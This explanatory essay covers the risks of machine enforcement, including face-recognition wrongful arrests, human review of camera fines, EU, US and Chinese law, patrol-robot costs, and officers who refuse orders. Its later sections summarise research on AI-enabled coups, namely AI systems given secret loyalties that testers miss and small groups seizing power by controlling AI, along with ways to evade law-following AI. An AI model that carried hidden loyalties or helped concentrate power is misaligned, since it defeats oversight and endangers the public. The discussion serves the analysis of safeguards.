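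Prosecutors dropped the charges after her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. By then she had lost her home and her car. Part of her detention in Tennessee involved an unrelated probation matter, so the face match doesn't account for all six months. But the police have acknowledged mistakes in the investigation, according to Lacsina's *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

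Facial recognition software compares one face with a large number of others and returns the closest. With enough photographs, it will usually find someone who looks like the suspect, even if the suspect isn't among them. A detective who then compares the two pictures is likely to see a resemblance, because the software selected the picture for that reason. Evidence from another source, such as a bank record or a phone's location, is a much better check on the match.

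More than a dozen known wrongful arrests in the United States in recent years have involved face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The harm can continue after a person is cleared. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man whose wrongful arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered officials to erase the case, but a police report remained.

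### Whether reviewers overturn the machine

When people raise concerns about these errors, authorities often respond by pointing out that a person checks the machine's output. The best figures on what such checks achieve are for Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras, and appear in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Step in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous step |
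|---|---|---|
| The software assesses a driver or passenger | 208.4 million | – |
| It flags a possible offence, and contractor's staff check it | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Two people at the state revenue office review it | 137,000 | 5% |
| The office issues a fine | 114,000 | 83% |

The contractor's staff rejected about 95% of what the software flagged, and the revenue office rejected about 17% of the rest. If these reviewers judged correctly, the software wrongly flagged only about 1.2% of harmless scenes. Yet about 19 in 20 of its flags were wrong, because offences were rare, with only about one assessment in 1,800 ending in a fine. Without reviewers, Queensland could have sent out well over two million wrongful fines in a year.

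These figures don't show how many errors got through. Anthony's fine was one that did, although under the process the auditors described, at least three people should have looked at his photographs. Reviewers who look at the same two pictures, and know that a colleague has already approved them, are likely to make the same mistake. If the contractor's staff let through even 1% of the wrong flags, about 26,000 would reach the revenue office, slightly more than the 23,000 cases it turned down. The total number of fines also includes some that the office later withdrew.

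The state's transport department audits the system weekly by comparing the software's results with human assessments. This can't reveal a mistake that the person and the software both make. To find those, the department could slip photographs of drivers known to be innocent into the queue and count how many the reviewers approve as offences.

Reviewers did worse when checking face recognition alerts. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. They were able to analyse 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26, but four people disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 were the wrong person. If the 16 dismissed alerts were all false, officers caught only about half of the known errors before acting on them.

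The software has improved since then, but the way officers discovered the errors still matters. A person stopped on the pavement could show that he was somebody else, so he faced an intrusive stop but not months in jail. The hidden operator of the queue robot also stopped many mistaken warnings before the robot spoke. He could see the scene as it happened, whereas reviewers of a traffic camera have only a photograph or two.

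### Who answers for the mistake

In Queensland, a private contractor owns and runs the camera software, the transport department holds the contract, and the revenue office issues the fines. State policy makes each public body accountable for decisions it makes with the help of AI, but the auditors found that the transport department had not completed the full ethical risk assessment that the policy requires.

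Responsibility was also split in the Lipps case, where an investigator from one police department used the software and a detective from another asked for the warrant. Lipps is suing the detective and the city that employs him. She accuses him of failing to check the software's output, not of using the software himself.

A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view of people who act on a face recognition match. A detective in Florence had accused Alain Vizcay Osorio of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, Judge Chad Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also denied the detective the immunity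 that often protects American officials from lawsuits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the case.

If other courts follow this ruling, officers will have a personal reason to look for more evidence. The ruling would be much less help to someone wrongly given a small fine, who has no arrest to sue over and little money at stake.

### European law in December 2026

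The EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places since 2 February 2025, with narrow exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. No force in the EU could therefore lawfully use live face recognition in the street to identify riders without helmets. Even for the permitted uses, the country must have passed a law that allows them, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. They may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

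The Act requires human oversight of the systems it lists as "high-risk", including software that identifies people by their faces at a distance, monitors and evaluates workers, or watches for cheating in exams. Makers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. At least two people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, although a country can exempt its police if it considers the rule disproportionate.

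These oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation has moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system did take effect in August 2026. A robot that spots bare heads without identifying anyone appears to fall outside the high-risk list, so the oversight rules may never apply to it.

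Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but the person generally keeps the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police investigating crimes.

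Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what the human reviewer does. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a city might still be subject to the rule on solely automated decisions if an officer approves every file from a robot without checking it.

Workers who get jobs through an app, such as couriers, have more specific protection under the EU's directive on platform work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must explain its decisions and reply in writing within two weeks when a worker asks for a review. It may not process data about workers' emotional state or collect data while they are not working. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that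 missed the deadline, a courier usually can't rely on the directive against a private company. The directive covers only platform work, so it doesn't protect an ordinary employee in a warehouse like Amazon's.

### Police robots in the United States and China

American rules on police robots come mostly from states and cities, and they cover what the police may buy and use more than how a person can contest an accusation based on a robot's report. Since 2022, police in California have needed an elected body to approve their written policy on drones and remotely controlled ground vehicles. That year, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. New York City requires its police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but doesn't require them to get the council's permission.

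Some states have gone as far as the Kentucky judge on face recognition. Since October 2024, a match alone has not been enough to justify an arrest in Maryland. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

China's general law on penalties covers much of what a traffic robot does. The revised Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, allows authorities to collect evidence with electronic monitoring equipment only if the equipment meets technical standards, is clearly marked and stands in a publicly announced location. Officials must review each record before using it as evidence for a penalty. They must also notify the accused promptly and make it easy for them to see the evidence and defend themselves. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can refuse fully automated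 decisions that have a major effect on them.

If courts treat the robot as monitoring equipment, a fine based on its records should come with a human check and a chance to reply. The penalty law doesn't cover spoken warnings that lead to no penalty, so a rider whom a robot wrongly scolds in front of a crowd has nothing to appeal. The requirement to publish locations also suits a fixed camera better than a mobile robot. A city that sent its robots to unannounced junctions to keep riders guessing might be unable to use their records to fine anyone.

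## Enforcement that needs few or no officers

Police can't be everywhere, so they choose which places, hours and offences to cover, and most breaches of minor rules go unpunished. Suppose a city has 2,000 officers and 5,000 junctions. After holidays, sickness and training, an officer works about 1,750 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so it takes five officers to keep one on duty day and night. The city therefore has about 400 on duty at any moment. Even if half of them stood at junctions full time, 24 in 25 junctions would have no officer.

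Authorities also put less effort into some offences than others. Oslo's camera operators stopped reporting street drug deals because the police cared more about traffickers, and Říčany sent no tickets to drivers less than 14 km/h over the limit. Litter and smoking get even less attention, because an officer who spends ten minutes on a cigarette isn't available to break up a fight. Machines that cost less per hour than officers would let authorities pursue more offences, and would make a government less dependent on the people who enforce its rules.

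### The cost of one corner

Police officers in Ohio earn an average of $59,000 to $77,000 a year, according to Tribune Chronicle's *technology is only great when it works* (2026). Private guards earn about $40,000, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The same article reports that San Antonio's airport tested a robot for a month, then turned down a one-year lease for $21,000.

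Dublin, Ohio, paid $67,548 for one patrol robot, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*. The robot worked in a parking garage from 25 July 2025 until the programme ended on 12 May 2026 (WOSU, 2026). New York leased its subway robot for $9 an hour (JOLT Digest's *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*). A walking robot that costs $41,860 in China runs for two hours and then charges for two, according to ChinaEVHome's *Chery-Backed AiMOGA Puts Humanoid Robot Up for Sale Online at $41,860* (2026), so covering a post continuously would take two robots. This robot isn't a police model, but its maker also wants to sell police robots.

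The table converts these prices into the cost of covering one corner day and night for a year.

| Who or what stands there | Published price | Cost of a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Five Ohio police officers | $59,000 to $77,000 each a year | $295,000 to $385,000 |
| Five private guards | About $40,000 each a year | $200,000 |
| Dublin's robot | $67,548 for 291 days | About $85,000 |
| New York's subway robot | $9 an hour | About $79,000 |
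| Robot offered to San Antonio's airport | $21,000 a year | $21,000 |
| Two walking robots taking turns | $41,860 each | About $28,000, if they last three years |

The staff costs exclude pensions and equipment, and the walking robots' cost excludes repairs. Other machines cost far more. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two robot dogs, including add-ons, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025).

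The robots also do less than an officer, so a city has to keep officers on call for them. Let *O* be the yearly cost of keeping one officer on duty day and night, *R* the cost of a robot, and *n* the number of robots that one officer can back up. Each corner then costs *R* + *O*/*n*, which is less than *O* only if

*n* > *O* / (*O* − *R*).

If keeping an officer on a corner costs $340,000 (*O*) and keeping a robot there costs $80,000 (*R*), robots save money only when each officer backs up more than 1.3 of them on average. In Times Square, officers had to accompany the single robot, so it added to the cost. If one officer could back up ten robots, each corner would cost $114,000, and the money that keeps officers on 10 corners would keep robots on about 30.

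It is much less clear that robots would make those 30 corners safer. Fox News reports that Dublin's robot led to no arrests, criminal cases or tickets, and that the city collected no other measure of its performance. Arrests are a poor measure of deterrence, but other buyers have been disappointed too. 404 Media reports that at least 13 of 21 American deployments since 2015 have ended. San Antonio's robot had trouble navigating and was slow to respond to door alarms. The robot's maker, Knightscope, has since bought a company that supplies human guards.

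If the machines improve, their presence will matter most for offences that aren't worth an officer's time. In their first weeks, the Hangzhou robots gave about 35 warnings an hour while on duty, according to Hangzhou government figures. An officer who spent five minutes on each rider could deal with 12 an hour.

Lawmakers set many fines on the assumption that the police will rarely catch anyone. Suppose a rider makes 40 trips a month without a helmet and an officer stops her once, so she pays 30 yuan. If machines fined her for every trip, she would pay 1,200 yuan under the same law. To keep her monthly total at 30 yuan, the city would have to cut the fine to 0.75 yuan.

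A government could also use the same equipment to enforce very different rules. Singapore's robots looked for smokers and for gatherings that broke the Covid-19 limits, and similar software could find a political meeting. If machines record everyone's small offences, an official can also choose to fine only the government's critics.

### Officers who refuse

A government that relies on people to enforce its rules has to consider what those people will accept. An officer can refuse an order, leak it to a journalist, carry it out slowly or ignore violations. In October 1943, many Danish police officers ignored or helped Jews escaping by boat to Sweden. Harbour cameras that sent footage directly to the German occupiers would have recorded the boats. The Germans disbanded the Danish police the following year because they no longer trusted them.

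Soldiers and police who refused orders have sometimes helped to end a regime. In Manila in February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos's commanders ordered marines to shell a camp held by rebel soldiers and surrounded by crowds of civilians. Colonel Braulio Balbas replied that he was still positioning his guns, and never fired. Marcos fled the next day. In Leipzig, in East Germany, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989 while thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready. Some militiamen had refused to serve, and the local authorities held the rest back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed.

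In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against demonstrators, but his refusal did not stop the army. It replaced him, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. His troops went in under other officers on the night of 3 June, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

In a rough calculation, replacing commanders who refuse makes an order much more likely to get through. Suppose the order must pass through ten commanders, each with a 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. It gets through 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). If the ruler can replace each commander who refuses once, with someone equally likely to refuse, it gets through 66% of the time. With a single operator controlling a fleet of machines, it gets through 80% of the time, or 96% if the ruler can replace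 the operator once. Real commanders influence one another, so a first refusal can lead to many more, or harsh punishment for it can prevent them.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared a century of resistance campaigns in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Part of the reason may be that soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that is already losing.

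### AI and seizures of power

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group needs only to control the systems. They describe three dangers. A head of state or a company's leaders could build an AI workforce personally loyal to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that testers fail to find. A few people could gain sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

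This argument is about future systems and depends on how much of the work machines can do. The robots now on Chinese streets can't hold a person or clear a square, so a ruler still needs people for that, but may need far fewer if machines do the watching. Suppose breaking up a demonstration of 10,000 people takes 1,000 officers, some of whom might refuse in front of the crowd. If software identifies the 50 organisers in advance, 100 loyal officers can arrest them at home the night before. Face recognition could therefore weaken the check that officers' refusal places on a ruler long before robots can use force.

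Soldiers' independence can also be dangerous, because most military coups happen when soldiers disobey the government. An elected government might be safer if its machines followed only lawful orders, but a machine that obeys whoever controls it protects that person even if they have no right to the post.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used news reports to identify 9,267 events of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and collected contracts in which police and other security agencies bought services from face-recognition firms. They compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

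Agencies bought more face recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. A simple comparison is therefore misleading, because places with more unrest also have more of the technology, even if it reduces unrest. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that the weather helped to cause. They used a statistical procedure to search combinations of 18 weather measures, such as rain and thunder, for those that predicted local unrest, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that already had more face recognition.

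The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller, at 0.69 instead of 0.92, where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more face recognition technology (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Having more cameras as well as more face recognition weakened the effect by over 60%, but cameras alone didn't reduce unrest. This fits the division of enforcement into parts, because a camera is much less useful against a crowd if nobody can identify the faces.

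Police hiring also fell in the year after a purchase, and a larger share of the new officers had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. The technology seems to have replaced some of the street officers a government might worry about.

The study has several limits:

- **Agencies chose what to buy.** The weather was outside anyone's control, but the purchases weren't, so places with more face recognition may also have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for income, population and government revenue. Past unrest didn't explain the result, and neither did police hiring.
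- **The comparison with other buyers is weak.** Face recognition bought by bodies outside the security services, such as public hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest. But the estimates are imprecise, and by a rough calculation the gap between the two kinds of buyer could be due to chance.
- **The figure of over 60% overstates the benefit.** In average weather, places with more cameras and more face recognition had more unrest, by 0.25 standard deviations. Adding that back, the predicted unrest in weather one standard deviation worse than average falls from 0.91 to 0.59, or by about a third.
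- **Most of the events weren't protests.** Protests made up a quarter, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The results were similar for each type.
- **The counts come from the news.** If officials who bought the technology also discouraged reporting, part of the fall would be in coverage. Beraja and colleagues think this unlikely, because Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest.

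Beraja and colleagues measured purchases of AI and unrest but didn't observe what the police did, so the technology may have frightened people away from protests or helped officers find protesters afterwards. They don't conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

The political scientist Xu Xu studied an earlier generation of Chinese digital surveillance in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Counties that adopted it arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents can repress those few people instead of having to keep everybody content.

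### The case for replacing officers

Officers can also use their independence to hit someone, favour a friend or take a bribe. Supporters of machine enforcement expect it to reduce all three, and some evidence supports them.

*Why Many Police Traffic Stops Turn Deadly* (New York Times, 2021) found that in five years American police had killed more than 400 drivers and passengers during traffic stops who had no gun or knife and weren't being chased for a violent crime. Fines sent by post avoid these encounters, but an officer still has to deal with a drunk driver in person.

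Machines can also remove an officer's personal bias. Goncalves and Mello estimated in *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021) that 42% of officers in the Florida Highway Patrol discriminated by race when they reduced speeding fines. A camera applies one threshold to every car, but this can still produce unequal fines across a city. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2022 that Chicago's cameras ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic areas at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Street design may explain part of this gap, since wide, fast roads encourage speeding.

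Bribery is common where officers deal with drivers alone. Observers sent by Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron rode with Indonesian truck drivers on 304 trips and saw them make more than 6,000 illegal payments, mostly to police, soldiers and staff at weighing stations. Cameras remove this opportunity for bribery, but a company can still bribe the official who buys them. John Bills, a former Chicago transport official, was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2016 for taking bribes to steer the city's red-light camera contracts to one company.

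Full records help only if somebody uses them. Australia's government had income records showing that the debts it had calculated by averaging people's income were wrong, but it kept demanding payment. Records also last, so footage that clears a wrongly accused driver this year could be used to identify people at a demonstration next year.

Places that can't hire enough officers could gain the most, but there is little evidence from such places. Salem, Oregon, put three robots in a parking garage for three months to deter trespassing. Complaints have been "drastically down" since the trial ended in April 2026, a police sergeant told 404 Media. He couldn't tell whether this was a lasting effect of the robots or the result of measures to slow traffic there.

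### Proposed limits and how they could fail

The simplest limit is to let machines only give warnings. The Hangzhou robots already work this way, and Popa notes that Chinese policing law gives powers of force to officers, not equipment. But software partly determines what a robot may do. An upgrade in September 2026 changed how the Hangzhou robots monitor their junctions, and another could let them issue fines. Police already monitor and dispatch the robots from a central platform, according to Reuters, so a new instruction could reach all of them at once. Cities would also have a reason to add fines, because warnings become less effective when riders learn that there is no penalty for ignoring them.

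Another proposal is to have a person confirm every penalty. Suppose 200 robots each give 110 warnings a day, and one warning in ten leads to a file. That makes 2,200 files a day. An officer who spends a minute on each file can read 400 a day, so six officers could review them all. Six reviewers may catch many mistakes, as Queensland's did, but they are a much weaker check on a ruler, who needs only six loyal people to fill the posts. Reviewers would be harder to replace if a court appointed them rather than the police, but only while the court is independent.

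A cap on the number of machines would keep a government dependent on human officers, but it is hard to decide what to count. A limit on robots would not cover software that watches thousands of existing cameras, and the Chinese study measured purchases of that kind of technology. A better cap might limit how many people a force can identify automatically in a day. Either cap would also restrict useful work, such as finding missing children, and a government with a majority could repeal it.

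Independent logs would partly replace officers who leak unlawful orders. The system would send a court or another body outside the police a copy of every order given to a machine, in a form that nobody could alter. A log of orders would be safer than a log of faces, which would become another tool of surveillance. However, the log reveals an unlawful order only after the machine has received it, and officials will fear exposure only if someone can punish them. In the Australian debt case, a tribunal member ruled against the method in 2017, but the scheme continued for two more years.

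Some researchers propose building machines that refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. This would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse unlawful orders. Testers could give a machine unlawful orders in simulations before it went into service to see whether it refused.

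But a ruler who controls the law can make an order lawful. China's government declared martial law in Beijing two weeks before the killings of June 1989, so a machine that checked only for legal authority might have obeyed. A ruler can also divide an order into harmless-looking pieces, asking one system to match faces, another to find addresses and a third to close a road. Whoever owns the machines may also be able to retrain them. However, a robot that wrongly refuses a lawful order could leave people in danger.

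Copies of a program also vary less than people do. If 1,000 officers each have a 10% chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse, and the others will see them do it. A thousand copies of one program given the same order will probably all refuse or all obey. A police force could get some variety by buying from several makers, but a ruler could then keep only the machines that obeyed.
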